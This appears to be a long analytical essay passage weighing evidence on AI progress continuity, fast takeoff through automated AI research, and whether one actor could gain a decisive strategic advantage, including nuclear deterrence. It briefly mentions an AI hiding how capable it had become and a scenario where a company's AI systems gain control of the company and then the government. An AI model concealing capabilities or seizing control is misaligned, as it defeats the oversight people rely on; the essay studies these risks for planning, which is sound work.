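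A new method can also break a trend. Google DeepMind admits that a wholly new way of building AI would upset its plans. A radically different training technique within the present paradigm could also produce a jump, though the company thinks this unlikely. Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, made such a jump. Physicists took a Nobel Prize-winning theory from 1957 to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at roughly that temperature, and the following year another did so above 90 kelvin. Google DeepMind acknowledges that no theory rules out jumps in AI, so its claim lacks even the theoretical support that the physicists had.

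The paper's last reason for doubt is elicitation, which means getting a model to use abilities it already has. Most studies of smooth scaling keep the prompts and tools the same while the models grow, so they would miss a jump that came from better prompts or tools. A developer can choose when to introduce its own improvements, but if outsiders discover one that works on a model already in public use, everyone gains the new ability at once, before anyone has tested it for safety. This seems the most immediate of the paper's reasons for doubt, because such a jump requires no new paradigm and hardly any new computation.

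### Which curve should be smooth

Yudkowsky and Soares object to arguing from smooth curves at all. According to a comment on *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay about the role of beliefs about continuity in AI safety, they expect that some smooth curves will fit the development of AGI in hindsight. They doubt that these will be the curves with the most practical impact, or that anyone can identify them in advance. Yudkowsky has used the first nuclear reactor as an example. An hour before the uranium pile could sustain a chain reaction, it almost could, but it produced hardly any power.

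In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Soares says he expects people to build new kinds of system, some of which will improve far more steeply than existing ones. This concerns him more than a sudden leap while one system is learning. The game-playing program AlphaZero had no break in its learning curve, but its makers had taken an earlier design apart and rebuilt it. Grace replied that by a jump she, too, usually means one system doing much better than its predecessor. They agree on much of what would count as a jump but disagree about how likely one is.

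The objection is strong against anyone who chooses the curve after seeing the result. It applies less to Google DeepMind, which specifies broad tests of ability in advance. Scores on those tests could still rise steadily while a few dangerous abilities crossed a threshold. But Yudkowsky's position is also hard to test, because he does not identify the curve that will break. Both sides would have to name their measures in advance for the results to show who was right.

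### Smooth in inputs, sudden in time

If AI becomes as good as human experts at AI research, Google DeepMind sees a "significant chance" of a large jump with respect to time. This may be the most likely way for progress to surprise people, but the wording of Google DeepMind's exclusion allows for it. Approximate continuity would still hold, because the research done by AI counts as an input.

A simple model shows what this permits. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a world in which installed computing power doubles every six months throughout. Ability runs on a scale from 0, an AI that automates coding, to 1, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Its rate of growth is the product of two things:

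- **research capacity**, which depends on the square root of the computing power used for research, and so doubles once a year;
- **research productivity**, which rises with the AI's ability and is ten times as high at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

AI takes about 15 months to get halfway up the scale and about three more to reach the top. Computing power grows more than fivefold during the first half but only about 40% during the second, so ability appears to rise very steeply in the second half relative to computing power alone. There can be no jump relative to research effort that includes the AI's higher productivity, because the model defines ability as the accumulated result of that effort. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and a smaller one would make the ending less abrupt. It is uncertain whether such feedback could sustain itself without more computing power or human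 labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that it does in 49% of simulations.

Google DeepMind's claim could still turn out to be false. The company would count it as a jump if abilities accelerated drastically relative to all the inputs, including research done by AI. But there is no agreed unit for AI's research effort, so after a surprising year, someone could always say that AI must have contributed more than people thought. Unless developers measure that contribution separately, and before they see the results, the claim risks becoming true by definition.

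The wording also weakens what the exclusion can support. Step-by-step testing requires intermediate systems and enough time to learn from them, and continuity guarantees the systems but not the time. *Continuity Assumptions* argues that intermediate systems are valuable in themselves, because developers might meet an AI that is bad at deception before one that is good at it, and so get more than one attempt at making AI safe. A commenter replied by imagining a new algorithm that takes a day to reach the level of a preschool child and another to reach superintelligence. Its progress is continuous, but the intermediate systems exist for only hours. The essay's author answered that developers with good enough monitoring could stop the training in time. The commenter actually expects the intermediate stage to last a year or two, but thinks that competition would rule out a pause even then. Someone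 else warned that an AI might hide how capable it had become.

Google DeepMind's answer is to have AI do much of the safety work, so that effort on precautions grows along with effort on abilities. This could make a very fast year manageable, but only if AI systems are good at safety research and honest in doing it, and developers give that research enough computing power while racing to improve their models. The absence of jumps doesn't guarantee any of these conditions. Having AI do safety work also does little for institutions outside the company. A regulator that needs six months to act would miss the second half of the curve in *Agreements Have a Clock*, however smooth it looks when plotted against research effort.

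## Checking the claim that there will be no fast takeoff

A takeoff could be fast even without a jump. Its speed would depend on how much AI research sped up once AI did it, and on what limited that speedup. Ruling out a takeoff within days takes much less evidence than ruling out one within a few years, and several arguments that are strong against the first are weak against the second.

### The feedback loop

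When AI systems do AI research, each improvement can increase the number of systems doing the research. If they find a way to run the same model on half the computing power, their developer can run twice as many copies on the chips it already has, and the extra copies can look for the next improvement. The fastest loop works through software alone, because developers can use better software almost at once, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

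The first automated workforce could be very large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates its size from the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that models produce. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model uses about 500,000 on a task that would take a researcher a day, so the workforce would be equivalent to about 20 million researchers. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, and it assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems. Even 2 million would be far more than the thousands of people who now do this work at the leading companies.

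*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why I. J. Good's intelligence explosion need not happen. Each improvement can make the next one harder to find, and if the difficulty rises quickly enough, progress will slow even as the workforce grows.

Economists describe this contest with a growth equation, which Google DeepMind uses in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*:

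(1/A)(dA/dt) = θA^(−β)I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, so the left side is the rate at which efficiency grows. I is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate; if it is lower, the growth rate less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as software improves.

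Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers, so I = cA, where c depends on the number of chips. The equation becomes:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θc^λ A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises with A, so growth speeds up without limit. This condition is usually written as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the "returns to research". With β = 1 and r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 87% as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would take only about eight times as long as the first. With r = 0.83, each doubling takes about 12% longer than the last. Physical limits would end the acceleration at some point, so using the equation doesn't require believing in infinite efficiency. For planning, the important question is how far efficiency would rise before then.

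### What the estimates of r show

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Their best data came from the chess program Stockfish, for which r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 and a 95% range of about 0.54 to 1.12. If we treat the uncertainty as a normal distribution, about 13% of it lies above 1, so the estimate is evidence against runaway growth but doesn't rule it out.

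It is also an estimate for a chess program. Erdil and colleagues call even their evidence that research effort drove Stockfish's progress weak, because they could not correct for influences running the other way (good progress may attract more contributors, for example). Their estimates for other fields are much less precise:

| Field | 90% interval for r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
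| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| SAT solvers (programs that solve logical puzzles) | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The median is above 1 in all four. Google DeepMind says these results are not statistically significant, which is fair for the first three, but the whole interval for SAT solvers lies above 1.

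More recent estimates for AI itself are higher. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Parker Whitfill, examines three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report its central estimates as between 1.2 and 1.9. Two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1.

Chan and colleagues calculate how these estimates would affect the pace of progress if nothing else slowed it. They start from the current pace, at which software improvements halve the computing power needed to train a given model about every 4.5 months. On average across the three subfields, λ exceeds β by 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the last. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today. At the low end, with r = 1.2 and β = 1, the same tenfold acceleration takes about two and a half years.

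The historical data could make estimates of r too high or too low. Computing power grew along with software in the years the estimates cover, so some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on bigger computers, which would make the estimates too high. The estimates also mostly leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better use of tools, which would make them too low. The data also come from periods of much slower growth than an intelligence explosion would involve. Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate rests on "shakier" data and assumptions than most people realise.

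Even a firm finding that r is below 1 would not show that takeoff will be slow. The value of r determines whether growth keeps accelerating after automation, but automation could also produce a large burst at the start. With the chess value of r and β = 1, if automation multiplied research effort by ten, growth would immediately become almost seven times as fast (10^0.83 ≈ 6.8). Growth would then slow, so the takeoff would fizzle out in the economists' sense, but the first ten doublings would still take only about a year, compared with nearly four years at the present pace. Those doublings would make the software a thousand times as efficient, which is much too fast a change for a government to handle.

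Complete automation is a strong assumption. Tadepalli instead models AI gradually taking over more research tasks while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. In this model, progress sustains itself only if two things improve quickly enough. AI must be able to do a growing share of the tasks, because otherwise the tasks left to people hold up the rest. It must also do more research per unit of computing power, because the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. The return for each must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates these returns at 3.45 and 1.07, respectively, but both 95% intervals extend well below 1.

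Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. It occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so the 49% mostly reflects uncertainty about this rate, and planners should not treat it as a settled probability.

### Whether computing power would be the bottleneck

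Google DeepMind's version of the growth equation ignores the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which makes growth look too easy. It also holds the total stock of chips fixed, which makes growth look too hard. The best argument against a fast software takeoff is based on the need for computing power. It holds that a million researchers sharing computers meant for a thousand would spend most of their time waiting.

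The strength of this argument depends on whether labour can replace computing power, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, abundant labour can make up for scarce computing power. If it is below 1, the scarce input limits progress, and runaway growth requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves, which few people expect.

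In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from how OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024, as chips became cheaper relative to researchers. Their first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour could easily replace computing power. Their second model accounted for the growth of near-full-scale experiments as AI models grow. It gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and means that labour can hardly replace such experiments.

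These results support opposite conclusions, and neither is solid. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no direct data on computing power for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what each company used for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. The two sources may define research differently, but nine times the computing power used for training is far more than a third of it.

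The main papers of 2026 do not give a better figure. Tadepalli leaves out computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and suggest that companies randomly give some teams extra staff and others extra computing power, then compare the results. They add that it would be much cheaper to ask research managers what they would expect to happen.

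One reply to the bottleneck argument, made in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, is that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. This helps less if experiments have to be close to full scale, because better algorithms let a company train a stronger model on the same chips, but testing that model still takes as large a share of the chips as before. The reply is much stronger if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. They already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, but it is unclear how far this can go.

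A real bottleneck can also leave room for very fast progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a standard formula in which labour and computing power are moderately hard to substitute for each other (an elasticity of about 0.83). Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by at most about 30 times. At that pace, ten years of progress would take four months. Ruling out a takeoff within months therefore requires showing that the limit is far lower.

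### How short each cycle can be

Another limit is the time each round of improvement takes. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the usual equations leave out this limit because they treat improvement as continuous. In practice, AI systems have to design a change, test it and often train a new model before the better model can start work. If each round takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number of rounds fit into any period. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite by any particular date, however large each improvement is.

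The length of a round matters more to planners than the infinity. Large training runs can take three months or longer. If every important improvement required such a run, no round could finish within a week, and a takeoff in days would have to happen in a single jump. The continuity assumption excludes jumps of that kind, so the evidence against them would also count against a takeoff in days.

Some rounds could take only hours or days, however, because an AI system could adjust its own weights with a little extra training or rewrite the software that gives it tools and instructions. Nobody knows how much such changes could improve the system before it needed a new model. The improvement would probably have to be very large to take AI from human level to far beyond it.

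### Physical experiments and institutions

Luuk argues that experiments in the physical world would prevent a fast catastrophe even if a superintelligent system already existed. The argument divides such a catastrophe into six linked conditions:

1. A superintelligent system exists.
2. It either has the knowledge it needs or lacks it.
3. If it lacks the knowledge, it acquires it quickly.
4. It quickly turns that knowledge into control over something dangerous.
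5. Its knowledge and control are enough to cause a catastrophe.
6. Someone or something soon misuses that ability.

"Quickly" means within minutes to a couple of weeks. Luuk mainly disputes the third and fourth conditions, arguing that new technology requires experiments that take months or years, and that well-designed institutions can require several people to approve a dangerous action.

Luuk tested these ideas in a simulation of an agent searching for useful discoveries among many useless hypotheses. The agent's intelligence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of choosing at random. Each test takes the same time for every agent. If 10% of the hypotheses are useful, an agent with an intelligence of 0.9 picks a useful one 91% of the time and an agent with an intelligence of 0.1 does so 19% of the time, so the first is about five times as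 fast. As useful hypotheses become rarer, this advantage approaches but never exceeds nine, the ratio of the two intelligence levels.

In the simulations, the cleverer agent's advantage ranged from 1.8 to 8.9. Adding compulsory waits for authorisation cut it from 8.6 to 2.8 in a digital setting, because the cleverer agent wasted little time on bad hypotheses and so spent a larger share of its time waiting. In the physical setting, where each test took 100 times as long, even a perfect searcher needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in the digital setting.

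The speed-up is capped because Luuk defines intelligence as a probability. A probability can't exceed 1, so an agent that starts at 0.1 can become at most ten times as good. Nothing in the model shows that human scientists belong at 0.1. Luuk also ran agents at 0.0009, for which the cap is 1,000 and the largest observed advantage was 82. The model allows for better choices of experiment but not for faster experiments, and it leaves out discovery by reasoning alone. The simpler result about delays is more useful. If a task requires slow tests, choosing them better can't reduce the total time below what the necessary tests take.

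This is a good reason to doubt that AI could invent and build new physical technology within days, but a poor reason to rule out a fast takeoff in AI itself, because Luuk's first condition assumes superintelligence. Luuk also accepts that purely digital work is an exception, since trial and error there can run at computer speed. AI research and many cyberattacks are mostly digital work.

Institutions also offer only partial protection. Society may take decades to adopt AI widely, but a company can use a new model for research the day it finishes training it, without outside permission. Institutions could offer more protection if they controlled something the research needs, such as data centres. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments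 could limit how much AI abilities may increase in a given period. Such a limit might prevent a fast takeoff, but no government has passed one, so planners can't count on it.

### How far AI had taken over AI research by late 2026

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from about 1% earlier in the year, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models. The figure measures how much work AI did and is weak evidence of how much faster the research went. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the research would go about 35% faster. The true effect could be smaller, because people had to supervise Claude, or larger, because Claude also helped with the work that people led.

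Other developers also report heavy use of AI. According to Chan and colleagues, Google uses it, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or generating research ideas. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power spent running AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months, though it probably started small. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Heavy use does not show how much research has sped up, because a company can use AI for nearly everything and still have to wait for the same experiments to finish.

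A company's announcement that it has reached "recursive self-improvement" would not settle the matter either. Cunningham and colleagues complain that people use the term for everything from a technology that contributes to its own progress, as most technologies do, to complete automation.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how close AI is to sustaining its own acceleration. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on it than Opus 4.7. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%. After models had gained about 16 points, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point. The fourfold figure is probably an overestimate, so the true gain per point may well be lower.

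That average would not show a recent change. If the last eight points had produced the whole fourfold gain and the first eight none of it, the recent gain would be 19% a point, above the threshold. If the real gain was only twofold, the same assumption would give 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think that the effect is growing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

AI could also ease a shortage of computing power by choosing experiments better, a skill that has improved rapidly since late 2025 according to *TasteVal*. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models released in 2025. These success rates do not show, however, how much computing power the better decisions would save.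 *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, also warns that gains over a few generations of models do not imply lasting acceleration.

AI progress may also speed up only in some areas. AI does best where results are easy to check, as they are for many improvements to algorithms but not for most other work. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would count as a takeoff in general ability only if it spread, which might well happen if the AI discovered a much better method of learning.

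### What forecasters expect

In a small study in August 2025, the evaluation group METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that growth in computing power, adjusted for better software, would triple by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster said 8%. Superforecasters had badly underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament, so their lower figure deserves some suspicion. In a larger survey that Google DeepMind cites, the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of machines outperforming people at every task. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that researchers still disagree about whether such an explosion is possible.

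Some people close to AI research expect AI to take it over soon. Cunningham and colleagues report that in May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues, including Clark, extrapolate a recent trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. If the trend continues, AI could carry out research projects lasting several months by the middle of 2028, though they call such extrapolations tentative.

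These dates are estimates of when the feedback loop might close, and don't show how fast it would then run. Someone could agree with Clark about 2028 and still expect the takeoff to last for years because experiments would slow it down. METR did ask about speed, but a threefold acceleration would only fit three years of progress into one.

### Days, months or a few years

The evidence against a takeoff within days is fairly strong. Training a new model takes too long, physical experiments take even longer, and the quick kinds of self-improvement would have to achieve far more than anyone has shown they can. Even in Chan and colleagues' calculation, which assumes no bottlenecks, the ninth doubling of efficiency takes about 16 days and comes after more than a year of obvious acceleration. The main weakness is that much of this case depends on nobody having found a faster method, and AI systems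 may soon be searching for one.

The case against a takeoff within months is weak. Such a takeoff would require nearly complete automation of AI research, followed by either a large initial burst or returns well above 1, without experiments slowing it too much. Researchers have shown neither that these conditions will hold nor that any of them will fail. Davidson's estimates of 10% and 25% for a takeoff of less than a year came before AI led a quarter of the research at a major laboratory. A planner who gives this scenario a probability below about 10% needs a better argument than the published ones.

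The evidence does not support ruling out a takeoff within a few years. One could happen even if progress does not accelerate. If software efficiency keeps doubling every 4.5 months, it will improve about 250-fold in three years, and if the computing power used for the largest training runs keeps growing fourfold a year, it will increase another 64-fold. Someone who says that AI will not go from human level to far beyond it in that time is predicting that progress will slow down or that such gains will make surprisingly little difference. Either prediction could be right, but a plan that needs three years of warning depends on one of them being right.

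## Checking the claim that no one will gain a decisive strategic advantage

The usual argument against anyone gaining a decisive strategic advantage is that rivals will stay close behind any leader, because jumps in progress are rare and knowledge leaks, and that they could unite against a leader that began to pull away. Kokotajlo has also often encountered the objection that a project could take over the world only if it innovated faster than everyone else combined. Since a leader can pull ahead without a jump, the usual argument depends mostly on rivals staying close and on that being enough to protect them.

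### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

In 2019 Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, even if the future resembled the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He argued that a thirty-year lead would have been decisive in that era, but his argument relies partly on guesses. One guess is that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910. He thought no country took over the world during the Industrial Revolution because several great powers advanced together and none could keep its inventions to itself for thirty years. Britain tried to, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the plans.

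An AI project would have an easier task because it would need to keep its secrets within one organisation for only a few years or months. Kokotajlo doubted that spies would become 10 or 100 times as effective just because research had sped up. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

In his toy model, each project can use every public idea plus its own private ones. Suppose that each year the world publishes 100 ideas, the leader adds 10 private ones, and the second-best project adds 8. After five years the leader is 10 ideas further ahead, though it has produced less than a tenth of the new ideas. If projects with more ideas also make discoveries faster, the gap grows even faster.

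Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in private ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a leader has 30 private ideas and its rival gains 10 ideas a year, so the rival is three years behind. If general progress speeds up and the rival starts gaining 100 ideas a year, it can gain those 30 ideas in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 private ideas.

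The effect on the lead depends on where the extra speed comes from. Kokotajlo imagined two identical cars joining a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. Projects that rely only on their own discoveries behave like this. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally, and the gap in time becomes much shorter. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. Replying to a reader, he said the corrected argument led to "something close to the opposite conclusion" wherever many projects share the progress.

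He withdrew only the claim that the lead would probably last. He still thought that a lead of four months to three years would be enough if it lasted, and that leads of this size are fairly common. He also thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain the advantage. The 30% is a guess, but he was right to focus on how much of the acceleration happens in private. AI that does AI research could raise that share, because a company can use an unreleased model on its own problems.

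A company that keeps its discoveries secret gives up sales, and competitors that sell theirs may outgrow it. This pressure is weakened because AI companies already earn money by selling the use of models that they never publish. A government could also pay for a secret project out of taxes. But secrets may not last as long as they used to. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) note that British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before anyone described it openly. They point out that a good enough AI could rediscover this kind of technical secret without any spying.

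A coalition could also form against the leader. Kokotajlo expected this to be hard because AI progress depended on rare, talented people talking face to face, which is harder to share than trade. That reason has probably weakened as AI systems take over more of the research, since allies can pool chips more easily than talent. His other reply, which holds up better, is that a successful coalition is in effect another project and could gain its own decisive advantage.

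### What a lead of three months is worth

Researchers can measure how closely rivals follow the leader, at least for released models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best open models with the best publicly available closed models. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

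A three-month lead might still be enough to dominate rivals if AI progress speeds up. When progress runs at k times today's pace, a lead of L months equals kL months of today's progress, so at ten times the pace, three months equals 30 months of today's progress. In December 2026, a developer with a 30-month lead would have that month's best models while everyone else was using those of June 2024, which came before OpenAI's first reasoning model.

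| Lead over the nearest rival | At today's pace | At 3 times the pace | At 10 times | At 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 9 months | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| 6 months | 6 months | 18 months | 5 years | 50 years |
| 1 year | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years | 100 years |

The calculation holds only if rivals are still L months behind after progress has sped up, and Kokotajlo's correction shows why they may not be. In the example with 30 private ideas, a tenfold acceleration cuts the lead from 36 months to 3.6, which still equals 36 months of progress at the old pace. The lead becomes more valuable only if the leader makes much of the new progress in private.

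Raschka's data offer a little evidence on whether leads shrink. The lag on the day of release was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, then 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo. There is no clear trend, and because progress did not speed up tenfold over those years, we can't infer from these data how a much faster pace would affect leads.

Whether a three-month lead would be decisive depends on the pace of progress and on how much progress dominance would require. The growth models in the fast-takeoff debate allow for ten times today's pace within a year and a half if nothing slows research down. At that pace, a three-month lead would be worth 30 months of progress at today's rate, far short of Kokotajlo's yardstick of thirty years. At 100 times today's pace, it would be worth 25 years, which is close. But the amount of progress required is even less certain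 than the pace, since Kokotajlo took his yardstick from warships and aircraft, and nobody knows how to convert it into generations of AI models.

The measured gap may also differ from the real one. Raschka compares only released models, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and its rivals have nothing comparable, a measured lead of three months is really six. The lead could be shorter if the rivals are holding models back as well. The leader's nearest rival may be another closed developer that is only weeks behind.

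Test scores also don't reflect computing power. Two countries with the same model are not equal if one can run ten times as many copies. Pruet and colleagues consider it an open question whether the country running more copies would make discoveries decisively faster, and they suggest tracking how much AI output each country can sustain.

A short lead is hard to use for anything that has to be built. Three months may be long enough to attack an enemy's computer networks, but not to launch thousands of satellites, however quickly AI can design them.

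### Why nuclear weapons may prevent dominance

Even a country with far better AI would face rivals with nuclear weapons. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in a 2025 piece for LawAI that nuclear deterrence matters more in the race to AGI than AGI itself. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani make the fullest case for relying on deterrence in their essay *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, published the same year. They note that the American economy is almost 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States struggles to get its way with either, largely because of their nuclear weapons.

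Deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. An attacker could try to remove it by destroying all the enemy's weapons at once, by disabling the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or by shooting down whatever the enemy launches. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI could help with each of these but would probably not be enough for any of them.

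Destroying all of an enemy's weapons at once requires near certainty of destroying each one. If an enemy has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all is only 37% (0.99^100). Even at 99.9% for each, it is about 90%. Submarines are a worse problem for the attacker. Winter-Levy told the 80,000 Hours podcast that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Submarines are also hard to detect, because seawater blocks radar and the ocean is noisy. Modern ones are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another.

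Winter-Levy and Lalwani say it would also be difficult, though not impossible, to test in advance whether a first strike would work. The attacker would have to rehearse thousands of steps that leave little room for error, without alarming the enemy into striking first. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's report of where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A leader who attacked despite doubts would risk losing whole cities.

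The enemy could also respond by covering roads with netting, building decoys, jamming sensors, or playing recordings of submarines underwater. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports Edward Geist's related argument that AI may help deception more than detection, and so help to preserve deterrence.

These are good reasons to doubt that AI will soon make a first strike safe, but weaker reasons to rule it out for decades. Winter-Levy acknowledges that the US Navy had periods between the 1960s and the 1980s when it was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open Atlantic. Similar periods could occur again.

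### How an AI leader might get around deterrence

The networks that carry launch orders are vulnerable in places. AI could help an attacker find mobile command posts, disable early-warning satellites or break into communications. Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that governments have built in a lot of redundancy, including command bunkers at least 700 metres deep in solid rock. A hacker would need constant access to the enemy's systems, and discovery could itself provoke retaliation. But an attacker may not have to destroy the network, since Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, suggests that cyberattacks could cause enough confusion or delay to prevent a launch before the first warheads land.

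Missile defence would reduce the certainty that an attacker needs. In the example of 100 launchers, an attacker that could reliably stop the missiles from three launchers would raise its chance of success from 37% to about 98%, which is the chance that no more than three launchers survive. The defence would help much less if one of the survivors were a submarine. Missile defence is also very difficult. A missile fired between the United States and Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive, travels at up to 20 times the speed of sound and can release decoys.

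Pimpale argues that defence has failed mainly because of its cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender loses because it has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. A country whose AI did most of its engineering might build interceptors for $100,000 each, which would make it worth building tens of thousands. The same savings could pay for satellites and underwater drones to track submarines.

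Pimpale's figures do not quite support this example. The example requires the price of an interceptor to fall a hundredfold. Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile. Even a tenfold cut would be hard to achieve. At the two space-launch companies whose accounts Pimpale uses, research and administration make up between half and 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, production costs would also have to fall by roughly 70% to 80%. Pimpale gives some reason to expect further savings, since a device that costs over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. And equal prices would still help a country with a much larger economy, because it could outspend its rival.

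A bigger difficulty is that Pimpale assumes the rival's costs stay the same. If the rival is a few months behind in AI, its engineering soon becomes cheaper too, and it can afford more missiles and decoys. Building the satellites and interceptors would take years, so the argument needs a lead that lasts for years, a claim that Kokotajlo withdrew.

Much faster progress would make nuclear forces harder to defend, because countermeasures take time to build. Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030 AI speeds up research on detecting submarines tenfold. By 2040 that research would have made a century of progress at the old pace, and the United States would not yet have deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that fully automated AI research might threaten deterrence in ways nobody can predict, and urge governments not to dismiss this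 possibility. So using deterrence to rule out a decisive advantage partly depends on ruling out a fast takeoff, and the case against a takeoff within months is weak.

A country could dominate others without going to war. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale counts the ability to disarm every nuclear rival without suffering unacceptable damage as a decisive strategic advantage. A country known to have this ability could make demands without launching an attack. Even when deterrence works, Winter-Levy explains to 80,000 Hours, it protects only what a state cares about enough to risk nuclear war, such as its territory or the survival of its government. A stronger country can still apply a great deal of pressure over everything else.

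Nuclear weapons also offer no protection against a takeover from within. Kokotajlo imagines a company taking over the American government through lobbying and activism, with help from advanced technology, rather than fighting it. The company's own AI systems would probably have gained control of the company first. Whoever succeeded would command the nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo gives no probability for this, and governments can tax, nationalise or break up a company that grows too powerful if they notice in time. But the scenario shows that an argument from nuclear deterrence cannot by itself support the claim that no one will gain a decisive advantage.

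### Strategies that depend on the answer

A government that thinks dominance is possible has a reason to race for it, or at least to prevent a rival from achieving it first. Racing makes sense only if the winner can control its AI. If dominance is impossible, the winner still gains economic and military benefits, but these may not justify the risks of hurrying.

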